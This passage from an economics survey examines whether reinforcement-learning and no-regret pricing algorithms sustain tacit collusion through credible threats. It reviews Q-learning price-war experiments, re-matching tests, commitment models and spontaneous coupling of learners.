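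The threshold problem remains NP-complete even when adversarial values can be computed quickly. In the organiser's game, these values require no computation, because a firm that can shut the scheme down can obviously secure 1, but the organiser still has to solve the formula. Requiring threats to be credible adds the task of finding a fixed point.

The new algorithm removes one obstacle for markets with two firms. Every zero-sum game is also a two-player threshold problem, because each of its SPEs gives both players exactly their adversarial values. A polynomial-time program for two firms would therefore also have solved zero-sum games in polynomial time, which nobody could do before 2026. The new result does not show that such a program exists, since two firms usually have some interests in common.

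### Random and simultaneous moves

The NP-completeness theorem covers games in which players move one at a time, see every move and do not randomise. Real pricing programs may violate all three conditions, and hidden moves raise separate problems.

Some games have an ε-SPE only if the players randomise. With ε = 0.01, Alice and Bob's game has none without randomisation, but Solan and Vieille's randomised ε-SPE gives Alice −1 and Bob 2. So if the test finds no ε-SPE, that doesn't rule out collusion between programs that use random numbers.

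The adversarial values don't explain this difference because, as Dorfman and Zwick note, neither player gains by randomising in a zero-sum game where the players take turns. When the players move simultaneously, even these values depend on randomisation. Suppose two firms each choose to run a promotion in the north or the south. Firm A earns 1 if they choose the same region, and firm B earns 1 if they don't. A always earns 1 if it sees B's choice before moving, and always earns 0 if B sees A's choice first. If they choose simultaneously, each can secure an average of 1/2 by tossing a coin. A graph on which they take turns would therefore give the wrong value, whichever firm moved first.

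Plain repeated games with two players remain easy. Let u(a,b) be the punished player's reward when it chooses a and the punisher chooses b. The punisher looks for probabilities q_b that make v as small as possible, subject to

$$\sum_b q_b\,u(a,b)\ \le\ v\quad\text{for every } a .$$

This is a linear programme, and the smallest v is the adversarial value. By the folk theorem for average payoffs, solving a second linear programme then shows whether some mixture of the one-round outcomes gives both players at least their adversarial values and meets the bounds. A computer can therefore solve the threshold problem in polynomial time for two firms that repeatedly set prices simultaneously, even if they randomise.

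With three firms, the punishers may be unable to coordinate. Suppose two firms want to punish a third, and each of the three chooses north or south. The third firm earns 0 if both rivals choose its region and 1 otherwise. If the rivals toss separate coins, both choose its region a quarter of the time, so it averages 3/4. No other independent probabilities hold it to less. If the rivals could both follow one coin that the third firm cannot see, they would always choose the same region and hold it to 1/2.

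When the punishers randomise independently, the probability of each joint action is a product of unknowns, so finding the harshest punishment is no longer a linear programme. The problem becomes linear again if the punishers share a source of random numbers that stays hidden from the firm they are punishing. Pricing programs could use a secret shared in advance, but firms that exchange such a secret are communicating, so their collusion is no longer tacit.

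## Whether learned punishments deter undercutting

The exact test for credible threats applies to players who punish only when punishing serves their own interest. Agents that learn by trial and error don't derive their pricing rules that way, so the rules may not punish undercutting, or may punish it when doing so isn't worthwhile. In a simulated market, an experimenter can check directly by stopping the learning, forcing one agent to undercut and watching how the other responds.

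### Price wars between Q-learning agents

Most of these experiments use tabular Q-learning. The agent keeps a table with a row for each situation and a column for each price. Each cell holds an estimate of the discounted profit that follows from charging that price in that situation. After charging price a in situation s, earning π and arriving in situation s′, the agent updates one cell:

$$Q(s,a)\ \leftarrow\ (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a)+\alpha\left[\pi+\delta\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\right].$$

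The learning rate α is the weight given to new experience. At first the agent mostly tries prices at random, but over time it increasingly picks the price with the highest estimate in the current row. When the experimenter stops both the updates and the random trials, the policy is frozen and assigns one fixed price to each situation. The method is popular with researchers because it is simple, but *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), a survey, finds little evidence that firms use it widely.

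*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) introduced the market design that most later studies copy. Two firms set prices simultaneously, choosing from 15 prices that run from just below the competitive price to just above the monopoly price. Each agent sees only the two prices from the previous period, so its table has 225 rows and 3,375 cells. The discount factor is 0.95. A session ends when neither agent's preferred price has changed in any situation for 100,000 periods. Sessions last from about 400,000 periods to several million.

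In the setting that Calvano and colleagues examined most closely, 1,000 sessions ended with an average profit gain of 85%. High profits alone are weak evidence of collusion in this market, since even random prices are above the competitive level on average. The experimenters therefore forced one agent to undercut for a single period, at the most profitable price for that period, and then let it return to its learned policy. The other agent responded by cutting its own price, for example from 1.78 to about 1.54. Both prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. The undercut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases and typically reduced the undercutting agent's discounted profit by 3–4%.

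Other results supported the same conclusion. Agents without memory, which cannot punish, earned only modest profit gains. Lowering the discount factor to 0.35 reduced the profit gain to 16%. After one agent undercut slightly, both then priced below the undercut price, which Calvano and colleagues thought would be hard to explain if prices were just returning to the level where they had settled. But they did not claim that the threats were fully credible. By their measure, about half of the sessions reached a Nash equilibrium, and very few reached a subgame-perfect equilibrium (SPE).

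In Klein's *Autonomous algorithmic collusion* (2021), firms take turns setting prices, as in the alternating price game. Each price lasts two periods, and the firm that moves responds only to its rival's current price, so its policy is one choice at each vertex of a graph. The agents can learn to reach collusive equilibria when the set of prices is small. As the set grows, they increasingly settle into price cycles that stay above the competitive level.

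In the alternating price game, which has only two prices, no deterministic policy that responds only to the rival's price makes permanent high prices credible. To deter undercutting, each firm would have to answer a low price with a low price. One undercut would then lead to low prices forever, and either firm could do better by returning to the high price, because its rival would follow. Adding a third, very low price can solve this problem. A firm can answer an undercut with the very low price, and both firms can treat it as the signal to return to the high price.

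### A losing undercut and a profitable plan

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso rebuilt the market of Calvano and colleagues, trained 1,024 pairs of agents for 2 million periods each and then froze their policies. The average collusion index was 0.67, close to the earlier result. This index corresponds to a price of about 1.775, and if both firms charge that price, their profit gain is about 86%.

The price war also reappeared. After a forced undercut, the partner's price fell by 0.30 on average. In 98% of pairs, both prices returned to their earlier pattern, after about five periods on average. The undercut lost money in 92% of pairs. On average, it raised discounted profit by 0.035 in the first period and lowered it by 0.208 afterwards.

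In this test, however, the agent goes back to its old policy after one period. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also computed the best-response gain, which is how much more an agent would earn by switching to the best strategy against its partner's frozen policy. It averaged 17.5% of discounted profit, and for one agent it was 93.7%. Only 124 of the 2,048 agents were playing a best response, and both agents were doing so in only one pair.

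A gain of 17.5% is more than undercutting alone could bring. At a price of 1.775, each firm earns about 0.32 per period. If an agent could undercut in every period and its partner never reacted, it would gain about 0.035 each time, or 11%. The best deviations must therefore, on average, lead the partner into situations where its table gives an even higher price than before. The gain must also last for many periods, since the first period has only 5% of the weight in discounted profit. An agent that followed such a plan would probably raise its long-run average profit too.

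These results are consistent with the single-round test for SPEs under discounting, because a plan has to pass that test after every history, including those in the middle of a price war. The forced undercut checks only one change in one situation. A policy can pass that check and still prescribe bad prices in many of the other 224 situations, and a planned deviation can take advantage of several of them in a row.

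The same point probably explains a conflict with the original study. Calvano and colleagues estimated that their agents lost only 0.2% by not playing a best response, and concluded that even a very clever opponent could hardly exploit them. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso read the 0.2% as the gain from changing a single price and then following the old policy. The original description fits that reading because Calvano and colleagues solved linear equations to get their figures, whereas the equations for a full best response are nonlinear because they contain a maximum in every situation.

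Small one-step losses can add up. With a discount factor of 0.95, an improvement worth 1% at every step can be worth up to 20% in total. Calvano and colleagues report an average loss of 1.8% across all 225 situations, so a full best-response gain of 17.5% would be consistent with their results.

Another possible explanation is that the newer agents had not finished learning. Their training had a fixed length and restarted from a random situation every 10,000 steps. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso therefore trained five more pairs without restarts and under the original stopping rule. A one-period undercut lost money in all five, and the best-response gain averaged 10.4%. Five pairs are too few to estimate the gain precisely, but they make it unlikely that unfinished training accounts for all of it.

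Lopes de Moraes and De Losso ask for a larger sample of this kind. They also limit their claims to tabular Q-learning in one market, with one demand function, one set of 15 prices and one discount factor. Agents that use neural networks might learn punishments that do depend on what the rival has done.

The agents miss the profitable plans because they stop exploring. As random trials become rare, play concentrates on a few situations near the usual prices, and the rest of the table keeps its starting values or reflects only a few visits. If this explanation is right, a larger table should make coordination harder, because the same amount of exploration has to cover more cells. With 2 million periods of training, the collusion index does fall as the table grows, from 0.64 with 15 prices to 0.33 with 50 and 0.23 with 200.

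### What the price war proves

Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022) show in *Artificial Collusion* that strategies with no collusive structure can produce a price cut followed by a recovery, a sequence that looks like punishment. To see what agents learn, they reduced the market to two prices, the competitive and the monopoly price. Each agent then faces only four situations and has 16 possible strategies, so the researchers could check all 256 pairs of strategies.

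Once random trials have died out, three of these pairs are equilibria at a discount factor of 0.95. In each, both agents use the same strategy. In the first, they always price low. The second is the trigger strategy, under which one undercut ends high prices for good. The third is win-stay, lose-shift, under which a firm prices high if both firms charged the same price last period and low otherwise. After an undercut, both firms therefore price low for one period and then return to the high price.

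Of 1,000 simulated runs, 41% ended in win-stay, lose-shift, 2.4% in the trigger strategy and 3.6% in permanent low prices. The remaining 53% did not end in an equilibrium. Den Boer and colleagues present this as evidence against systematic collusion, since most runs fail to reach a collusive equilibrium. But their definition of equilibrium requires a best response in every situation, so the equilibria that were reached are also subgame-perfect. So about two in five pairs of agents in this very small market learned credible threats.

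Win-stay, lose-shift can also be used to check the other tests that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso ran. It is an SPE, so any test that it would fail cannot tell credible threats from empty ones. In one test they forced an agent to raise its price to the monopoly level. In 960 of the 1,024 pairs, the partner responded by cutting its own price, on average to about 1.51, much as it did after an undercut. *On Algorithmic Collusion and Reward–Punishment Schemes* (Epivent and Lambin, 2024) had reported the same response. This result does not show that the threats are empty, because win-stay, lose-shift also responds to any difference between the two prices, whichever firm caused it. Still, a rule that treats a move towards the cartel price like an undercut does not seem designed to deter undercutting. Epivent and Lambin accept that such a response can be part of an equilibrium, though they know of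 no human cartel that behaves this way.

The recovery of prices is no more conclusive. In 914 of the 1,024 pairs, the two frozen policies lead to the same final pattern from all 225 situations, so prices would recover after any disturbance. Even tables filled with random numbers brought prices back in 70% of trials, although they took 14 periods on average, compared with five for the trained agents. These results weaken the case that the recovery is forgiveness after a punishment. They do not show that the punishment is empty, because win-stay, lose-shift also leads back to high prices from every situation.

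In another test, each agent faced a scripted opponent that priced high until it was undercut, then charged the competitive price forever. The agents started at the high price and only had to stay there. Within four periods, 77% of them had undercut, and they never returned to cooperation. Four of the five agents tested from the longer training did the same. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso wrote two working punishment rules by hand into tables of the same size, so the design of the table does not explain the undercutting.

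This result makes it very unlikely that the agents have learned anything general about what happens to firms that undercut. But the scripted opponent was unfamiliar to them, and equilibrium within a pair requires each agent only to best-respond to its actual partner. Of these tests, only the best-response gain bears directly on whether a pair's threats are credible, and nearly every pair fails it.

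### Agents with new partners

In a real market, a firm might train its agent in a simulation and then deploy it against rivals it never faced in training. Three studies have tested this situation by re-matching agents from different training sessions.

Calvano and colleagues switched off random trials but let the agents keep updating their tables. The profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%, then recovered most of the way in less than a tenth of the original training time.

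In *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022) froze the agents' policies completely. Their version of the market has 20 prices and several cost levels, and pairs trained together reached profit gains between 70% and 87%. When agents played new partners from an identical market, the gain vanished on average and did not return however long they played. When the new partner also had a different cost, the gain fell by 72% on average.

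Lopes de Moraes and De Losso repeated the exercise with 2,000 random matchings, and the collusion index fell from 0.67 to 0.13. It fell just as far when the new partners had both learned to charge the same price, so disagreement about the price level did not cause the drop. Instead, the agents lacked a shared way of returning to that price from other situations.

Eschenbaum and colleagues attribute the collapse to overfitting, meaning that each policy suits the habits of one particular partner. They describe two pairs that had settled on the same high price and differed only in the random numbers used in training. The pairs punished undercutting in quite different ways, and when one agent from each pair met, the two could not settle into the old price pattern.

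This would also happen to players with perfectly credible threats, because the folk theorem allows many equilibria and strategies from different equilibria need not be compatible. Re-matching is therefore weak evidence of whether a pair's threats are credible while the pair lasts, but it matters a great deal for how easily agents trained separately could collude when they first meet.

Eschenbaum and colleagues also found that high prices can survive re-matching when each agent sees only its own last price, not its rival's. Where costs were higher, training still produced high profits, and agents earned practically the same with new partners as with old ones. A frozen agent that cannot see its rival's price cannot punish an undercut, so no threat supports these prices. Each agent could gain by pricing as if the game had only one round, and the other would never respond.

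### Genuine and spurious collusion

*Algorithmic Collusion: Genuine or Spurious?* (2023), by the same economists as the 2020 study, defines collusion as genuine if punishment makes undercutting unprofitable, and spurious if the agents have failed to recognise that undercutting would be profitable. According to Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, the article counts the 2020 study's agents as genuine colluders because of their price wars and because their profits depend on the discount factor. Its example of spurious collusion is a pair of agents whose high prices come from over-optimistic starting values in their tables.

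The profit gain falls as the discount factor is lowered, which gives some support to the view that learned punishments really deter undercutting, since threats should matter less to agents that care less about the future. But the discount factor also affects learning. Calvano and colleagues note that lowering it makes a Q-learning agent replace old information faster, and they use this to explain why the profit gain rises slightly when the factor falls below 0.35. Part of the earlier fall could have a similar cause.

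*Learning to Charge More* (2025) gives theoretical support for the view that such collusion is spurious. Its Q-learning firms settle on a high price because they never learn what undercutting their rivals would be worth. It also cites work by Abada and Lambin that attributes seemingly collusive prices to imperfect exploration.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso place their own agents between genuine and spurious collusion. The price war deters the single undercut that Calvano and colleagues tested, so the collusion is genuine in that respect, but it is spurious in that the price war does not deter the best deviation, which no agent ever tries. This seems the fairest description of the evidence. A rival that experiments only with brief undercuts would find them unprofitable and stop, while a rival that could study its partner's frozen policy would not be deterred.

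The choice of remedy depends on whether punishment sustains the collusion. Sivachandran and Paleja (2026), in *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games*, assume that colluding Q-learning agents use penal codes of the kind Abreu described, a modelling assumption they say the price wars of 2020 support. Their method reduces an agent's reward whenever its behaviour depends on whether its rival has just deviated. It lowers prices substantially in their simulations, but their proof covers only collusion that rests on punishment. The agents of Eschenbaum and colleagues that see only their own prices would incur no penalty, because their behaviour cannot depend on what the rival did.

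In the version of *Artificial Collusion* published in *Management Science* in June 2026, Den Boer and colleagues accept that Q-learning can find collusive equilibria, but argue that it does so only on timescales irrelevant to the firms' objective. They see no reason yet for competition authorities to be especially suspicious of pricing algorithms, except those that carry out a cartel agreement or whose programmers intend them to collude. Their argument about timescales is strong for Q-learning agents that start untrained in a live market. But buyers pay just as much when high prices result from poor exploration as when a credible threat supports them, so the absence of a threat is not in itself reassuring.

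### Agents that maximise average profit

All the Q-learning agents discount future profit. Frick's agents maximise their long-run average profit, so they are closer to the players in the theory of mean-payoff games. They use soft actor-critic, an algorithm in which one neural network estimates the value of each price and another chooses prices from a continuous range. Each experience also changes the estimates for similar prices, which makes learning much faster than updating a table one cell at a time, as Q-learning does.

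Frick ran 100 simulations of 50,000 periods each in the market model used by Calvano and colleagues. The final profit gain ranged from 10% to 60% and averaged about 30%. If both firms charge the same price, a profit gain of 30% corresponds to a price of about 1.56 and a collusion index of about 0.2, far below the levels that Q-learning reaches.

To test for punishment, Frick froze the agents, let prices settle for 50 periods and forced one agent to undercut for one period. The undercut did not pay in 36% of these tests. In those cases, the other agent typically cut its price for one period, and both then raised their prices step by step, each matching the other. With three firms, the undercut did not pay in 30% of tests.

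A single undercut does not change a long-run average if prices later recover, so Frick compares profits over the first 100 periods. One measure applies a discount factor of 0.95 to allow comparison with Calvano and colleagues. The other is a plain average, which gives the 36% figure.

The test judges undercuts by discounted profit, which the agents did not learn to maximise. A lower discount factor would make more undercuts count as profitable. Under the agents' own objective, an undercut followed by a full recovery leaves the long-run average unchanged, so it is neither attractive nor deterred. The 36% figure therefore indicates whether the agents respond to undercutting strongly enough to cancel a short-term gain, but it is not the share of runs in which credible threats deter an agent that maximises only its average reward.

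The profitable undercuts brought very little, and the median gain over all tests was 0.003%. But prices so close to the competitive level leave little to gain from undercutting, even without punishment. If both firms charge 1.56, the best undercut raises one period's profit by about 1%, which is 0.01% when averaged over 100 periods. An unprofitable undercut is not a clear sign of collusion either. After 10,000 periods, when prices were still close to competitive, 41% of undercuts were unprofitable, more than at the end.

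A single undercut can change the long-run average reward only if prices then settle at a different level. Frick illustrates this with one run in which prices can settle at either a high or a nearly competitive level. Prices return to the high level after a small undercut but stay at the low level permanently after a large one. For agents that maximise their average reward, this permanent loss deters a large one-period undercut, whereas a brief price war does not.

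Brief price wars can still deter repeated undercutting, as they do in the alternating price game. Testing this would require letting one agent deviate forever and measuring its long-run profit. Frick's closest check repeats the same undercut for five periods. Of the undercuts that were unprofitable when made once, 83% were still unprofitable when repeated. But profits over five periods, like profits over one, have no effect on a long-run average, so it is still unknown whether these agents deter permanent undercutting, which is what matters for their stated goal.

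Frick also mentions results with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm from a family that developers also use to fine-tune language models. The PPO agents reached profit gains above 80% in about 5,000 periods, ten times faster than soft actor-critic. They priced high whatever their rival did and never punished undercutting, so either firm could have undercut the other indefinitely without retaliation.

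### Which equilibrium the agents reach

The table lists the strongest equilibrium property that the evidence supports for each set of frozen agents.

| Agents | Equilibrium property |
|---|---|
| Q-learning with two prices (den Boer and colleagues) | SPE with punishments in about 43% of runs, SPE with permanent low prices in about 4%, none in 53% |
| Q-learning with 15 prices (Calvano and colleagues) | Nash equilibrium in about half of sessions by their own measure, which may cover only single changes of price; SPE very rarely |
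| Q-learning with 15 prices (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso) | Robust to one particular undercut in 92% of pairs; Nash equilibrium in one pair of 1,024 |
| Q-learning without sight of the rival's price (Eschenbaum and colleagues) | None when prices are high |
| Soft actor-critic (Frick) | Robust to one particular undercut in 36% of tests, judged over 100 periods |
| PPO (Frick) | None |

Describing agents that learn imperfectly as playing an ε-SPE might be reasonable, but it is informative only when ε is small. Profits in these markets are bounded, so every pair of strategies is an ε-SPE if ε is large enough. For the agents of Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, ε is not small. Even in the situation where a pair settles, it must be at least as large as the bigger of the two agents' best-response gains, which averages at least 17.5% of profit. Situations that the agents rarely visited in training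 may require a larger ε. Nobody has calculated ε for Frick's agents, because the small gains in those tests come from one specified deviation rather than the best one.

A weak subgame perfect equilibrium (SPE) also doesn't show that punishments deter undercutting, because firms that maximise only their long-run average reward can reach one without any threats. If they belonged to such firms, all 914 pairs whose prices return to the same pattern from every situation would be weak SPEs, and so would the PPO agents, which never punish.

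## Threats from agents that keep learning

Equilibrium theory assumes that players fix their strategies in advance. A pricing agent whose behaviour changes over time does not necessarily violate this assumption. People use the word "non-stationary" for three different things, and only one of them violates the assumption.

An agent's behaviour may change because its strategy depends on the history of play. In the alternating price game, a firm that prices high until someone undercuts, and then prices low forever, changes its price without changing its strategy. Such strategies are normal, and all the theorems on credible threats cover them.

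An agent may also change because it learns. A learning algorithm, together with its starting values, is a rule that assigns a next price, or probabilities over prices, to every history. If the algorithm counts as the strategy, it is as fixed as a trigger strategy. The definitions of Nash equilibrium and subgame-perfect equilibrium (SPE) then apply unchanged, and two learning algorithms in equilibrium can earn only what the folk theorem allows. The exact test of Brice and colleagues is less useful here, because it assumes that players do not randomise, whereas most learners experiment at random. None of these theorems shows that a particular learning algorithm is an equilibrium strategy. In equilibrium, no firm can gain by using a different algorithm while its rival keeps learning. The best-response gain against a frozen policy does not test this condition, because a frozen rival never adapts.

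Someone outside the game, such as an agent's owner, may retrain or replace the agent. The agent's strategy then no longer determines what it will do, and no equilibrium theorem applies. Guarantees that hold against every opponent still apply. For example, a firm that always prices low in the alternating price game still earns an average reward of at least 1, however often the other firm changes its program. Further results require treating the owners as players who choose programs.

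### High prices from a learner that never sacrifices profit

*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2025) analyses learning algorithms as strategies in this sense. In its model, two sellers with no costs compete for a buyer who will pay up to 1. Each seller chooses a price from 1/k, 2/k, …, 1. The cheaper seller makes the sale, and the sellers split it if their prices are equal. The monopoly price is 1, and the competitive price is at most 2/k, which is close to zero when k is large.

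One seller, the learner, uses a no-regret algorithm. Regret is the difference between what the learner earned and what the best single price would have earned against the same rival prices. Let p_t be the learner's price in round t, q_t the rival's, and u the learner's profit. An algorithm is no-regret if, for every sequence of rival prices,

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}u(p_t,q_t)\ \ge\ \max_p\sum_{t=1}^{T}u(p,q_t)\;-\;r(T),$$

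where r(T)/T tends to zero as the number of rounds T grows. Several standard algorithms have this property. The comparison takes the rival's prices as given, so it ignores how the rival would have reacted to a different price.

The other seller, the optimiser, may use any strategy that earns at least as much as picking a price uniformly at random in every round. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that both sellers then earn at least a constant fraction of the monopoly price per round, no matter how fine the price grid is.

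A small example shows why. Suppose prices range from 1 to 10 euros, and the optimiser tosses a coin in every round to choose between 5 and 10, whatever the learner does. The learner's average profit then depends on its own price as follows.

| Learner's price | Share of sales | Average profit |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | all | 4.00 |
| 5 | three quarters | 3.75 |
| 8 | half | 4.00 |
| 9 | half | 4.50 |
| 10 | a quarter | 2.50 |

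The best price is 9, and every other price earns at least 0.50 less per round. If the learner's total regret over 10,000 rounds is 200 euros, it charged a price other than 9 in at most 400 of them. The buyer therefore pays 5 in about half of the rounds and 9 in the other half, an average of about 7, compared with a competitive price of 1 or 2.

The general proof follows the same steps. Against a fixed distribution of prices, a no-regret learner must play a best reply in almost every round. If the optimiser sets its prices at random, that best reply is well above zero, because undercutting its lowest prices would bring in very little. The optimiser therefore makes some sales at substantial prices. The learner also profits. If the optimiser earns an average of c per round, it must charge at least c/2 in at least a share c/2 of the rounds. The learner could have earned c²/8 by charging c/2 throughout,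 so it earns nearly that much or more.

The proof guarantees the optimiser only about 1% of the monopoly price, but the actual figures are much larger. If the optimiser picks prices uniformly at random from a very fine grid, the learner's best reply is half the monopoly price. The learner then earns 1/4 of the monopoly price and the optimiser 1/8, so the buyer pays 3/8 on average. For the optimiser's best fixed distribution, Arunachaleswaran and colleagues find numerically that each seller earns about 1/e of the monopoly price, or 37%, and the buyer pays about 74%.

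The two algorithms can even be in equilibrium. This requires the learner to have no swap regret, meaning that it would not have gained by replacing one of its prices with another every time it used that price. Its rival then cannot do noticeably better in the long run than by playing the best fixed distribution over prices, and no other strategy would do noticeably better than the learner against that distribution.

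Neither seller gives up profit to punish the other, which is why Arunachaleswaran and colleagues describe the algorithms as containing no threats. But the learner's adaptation still deters the optimiser from undercutting. In the example, the optimiser could charge 8 in every round and earn 8 instead of 2.50 for a while. The learner would then discover that 7 is its best price, and the optimiser would sell nothing. If a threat is any part of a strategy that responds to a deviation, this adaptation is a threat, and it is credible because it is profitable for the learner. It remains credible after every history if the sellers maximise their long-run average reward and the learner's guarantee covers every horizon, because a finite stretch of earlier play adds only a bounded amount to the learner's regret. The sellers' strategies then form an ε-SPE for a small ε, and the optimiser needs this ε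 to break ties between the learner's best replies.

The optimiser may also be a learner, such as a reinforcement learning algorithm. Prices are still high as long as it earns at least as much as random pricing would. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues note, citing earlier work by Nadav and Piliouras, that even two no-regret learners can end up with high prices. But prices converge to the competitive level if both use common no-regret algorithms that favour the prices that have done best on average so far. In the coin example, the optimiser avoids this because its fixed distribution commits it to forgoing some sales.

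### Programs as commitments

In *Pricing Algorithms and Tacit Collusion*, Salcedo (2016) treats the choice of any pricing program as a short-run commitment. In a two-day example, two firms earn 2 each per day if both price high and 1 each if both price low. If their prices differ, the low-priced firm earns 3 and the other earns nothing. Firm 1 runs tit-for-tat, which begins with the low price and then copies firm 2's previous price. Firm 2 knows which program firm 1 is running, and with probability μ firm 1 gets a chance to replace it overnight.

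If firm 2 prices low on the first day, it earns 1 that day. On the second day it earns 1 if the program is still running and at most 3 if it is not, so its total is at most 2 + 2μ. If firm 2 prices high on the first day and low on the second, it earns 0 on the first day. On the second day it earns 3 if the program is still running and at least 1 if it is not, so its total is at least 3 − 2μ. Firm 2 therefore prices high on the first day if μ is below 1/4. Without the program, both firms would price low on both days.

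In the full model, customers and chances to revise the programs both arrive at random. Salcedo proves that if customers arrive often and revisions are rare relative to the interest rate, the firms' joint profits eventually come close to the monopoly level in every subgame-perfect equilibrium.

The last condition is demanding. Lamba and Zhuk (2022), in *Pricing with algorithms*, measure how much a firm values what happens after the next revision by

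$$\beta=\frac{\mu}{r+\mu},$$

where μ is now the number of revisions per year and r the yearly interest rate. With five revisions a year and interest of 5%, β is about 0.99, whereas Salcedo's theorem needs it to be close to 0.

In the accommodate-or-fight game, firm 2's threat to fight is empty because fighting for ever earns it 0 and accommodating earns it 1. Suppose firm 2 installs a program that carries out this threat, and firm 1 knows it. If the war is irreversible, the program only has to stay in place until it responds. A program that responds within a second starts the war before its owner can intervene, so firm 1 stays in its own part of the market.

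Now suppose that firm 2 can call off the war and accommodate whenever it revises its program. After a breach, firm 1 earns 0 until the revision and 3 per step from then on, which is worth 3β on average, compared with 2 for staying. The program deters firm 1 only if β is at most 2/3. At 5% interest, firm 2 must therefore revise its program no more than once every ten years on average. If firm 1 cares only about its long-run average reward, no temporary commitment deters it, because the zero rewards before the revision don't lower that average.

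A program that changes slowly can make an empty threat believable if the rival knows the program before acting and the punishment does enough damage to matter before the owner can intervene. Learning can undermine this commitment, because an agent that loses money each time it fights may learn to accommodate the rival, even though in equilibrium theory, punishers keep expecting deviators to comply.

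Programs can also help firms collude when firms revise them often. In Lamba and Zhuk's simplest model, there are two prices, and a program only specifies how to respond to the rival's current price. It can always price high, always price low, copy the rival or do the opposite. Suppose one firm's program always prices low. The other firm can switch to a program that copies without losing profit, because both prices stay low until the first firm revises its program. The first firm then does best to copy as well and start from the high price, so permanent low prices are not an equilibrium.

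With the rewards of the alternating price game, their conditions imply that both firms end up pricing high for every β between 0 and 1. With more than two prices, at least one firm eventually earns at least roughly the monopoly profit.

These results assume Markov perfect equilibrium, in which a firm's choice depends only on its rival's current program. If firms may also respond to earlier events, Lamba and Zhuk find many more equilibria, including some with conflict. *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* (2026) also finds that competition can survive. It compares all pairs from a set of 67,068 programs for two sellers who compete to be a marketplace's default offer. Every price above the minimum is an equilibrium outcome under a rule that keeps the current price after winning the default position and matches the rival's price after losing it, but always charging the minimum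 is an equilibrium too.

Another weakness is that firms must find out what their rivals' programs do. *AI, Algorithmic Pricing and Collusion*, an early version of the study by Calvano and colleagues, points out that Salcedo's conclusion depends on algorithms decoding each other and staying unchanged while they do so. A firm can decode the programs of Lamba and Zhuk by trying each price once. A program with a long memory could take far longer to decode, and a program that learns might change during the attempt.

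Commitment can raise prices without any punishment. Brown and MacKay (2023), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, study five online retailers that sell allergy medicines. Two changed prices within an hour, one daily and two weekly. The daily seller charged about 10% more than the fastest one for the same products, and the weekly sellers charged about 30% more.

In Brown and MacKay's model, a fast firm commits to giving its best response to whatever a slow firm charges. The slow firm knows that a price cut would bring a quick response, so it has less reason to cut. Both charge more than if they set prices simultaneously. In a version fitted to the data, Brown and MacKay estimate that this raises average prices by 5%. They also note that higher competitive profits may make collusion by punishment harder, because a return to ordinary competition is then a weaker punishment.

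### Coupled estimates and untested beliefs

Two learners can also keep prices high when neither has made a commitment. *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (Banchio and Mantegazza, 2022) shows how this happens with agents that have no memory of past prices and keep only one value estimate for each of their own actions.

In one pricing example, two sellers with no costs each charge either 0.5 or 2. They earn 1 each if both charge 2, and 0.625 each if both charge 0.5. If their prices differ, the cheaper seller earns 1.25 and the other earns nothing. In a single round, a seller therefore earns more by charging 0.5, whatever the other charges.

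Suppose both agents usually charge 2 and occasionally try something else. Their estimates for 2 stay near 1. An agent that tries 0.5 earns 1.25, so after enough trials it switches to the low price. The other agent now earns nothing at 2 and soon switches as well. Both then earn 0.625, and their estimates for 0.5 fall. Their estimates for 2 barely change because they rarely charge it, so those estimates still mostly reflect rounds in which both charged 2. Before long 2 looks better again, and both return to it. Banchio and Mantegazza call this spontaneous coupling. The agents experiment independently, but their estimates move together because each agent's profit depends on what both do.

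Coupling requires that experiments be rare. Banchio and Mantegazza calculate how rare in a game where two players each decide whether to put 2 dollars into a common pool. The pool grows by a factor g between 1 and 2, and the players share it equally. Keeping the money is always better for the individual. If both learners start with the same estimates and act at random in a share ε of rounds, lasting cooperation is possible when

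$$\varepsilon\ <\ 1-\sqrt{\frac{2-g}{g}} .$$

For g = 1.8 the limit is two thirds, far above the 10% or less that researchers usually choose. At 10%, cooperation is possible for any g above about 1.1. The players then cooperate at least half the time, but not always.

The coupling disappears if an agent updates all its estimates at the same speed, for example by calculating after each round what every price would have earned. In the pricing example, the estimate for a price of 2 then falls towards zero while the rival charges 0.5, and both agents settle on the low price.

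An agent without memory can still punish undercutting if it keeps learning. Suppose one seller permanently switches to a price of 0.5. With a learning rate of 0.05, the other agent's estimate for a price of 2 falls from 1 to below 0.625 after ten rounds of earning nothing, and it then switches to the low price. The undercutting seller earns 1.25 per round for ten rounds, then about 0.625, which is less than its average before the switch. It would earn 1.25 per round forever against an agent whose policy is frozen, so freezing a learner can remove the response that makes undercutting unprofitable.

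When agents stop experimenting, coupled learning can leave them in a self-confirming equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, each player does what is best given its beliefs about the others, and these beliefs are correct about everything that happens. They may be wrong about what would happen if a player acted differently, because nobody tests them. Suppose that both firms in the alternating price game always price high because each mistakenly believes that undercutting would start a permanent price war. Since neither firm undercuts, neither discovers its mistake, so their strategies form a self-confirming equilibrium even though they are not a Nash equilibrium.

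Lopes de Moraes and De Losso suggest that their frozen Q-learning pairs are in a self-confirming equilibrium, though they call this an interpretation rather than a theorem. It fits their finding that the agents miss profitable deviations they have never tried. Unlike credible threats, a self-confirming equilibrium could break down if the agents experimented and found that undercutting is profitable. They would have to run the right experiments, however, because a single undercut usually loses money in the Q-learning market.

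### Agents that adapt after deployment

A firm that deploys a trained agent must decide how much the agent should keep learning. In *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026) model this decision as a game between owners. Each owner chooses a type of pretrained policy and a learning rate for adapting it, and the agents then compete for a limited number of rounds.

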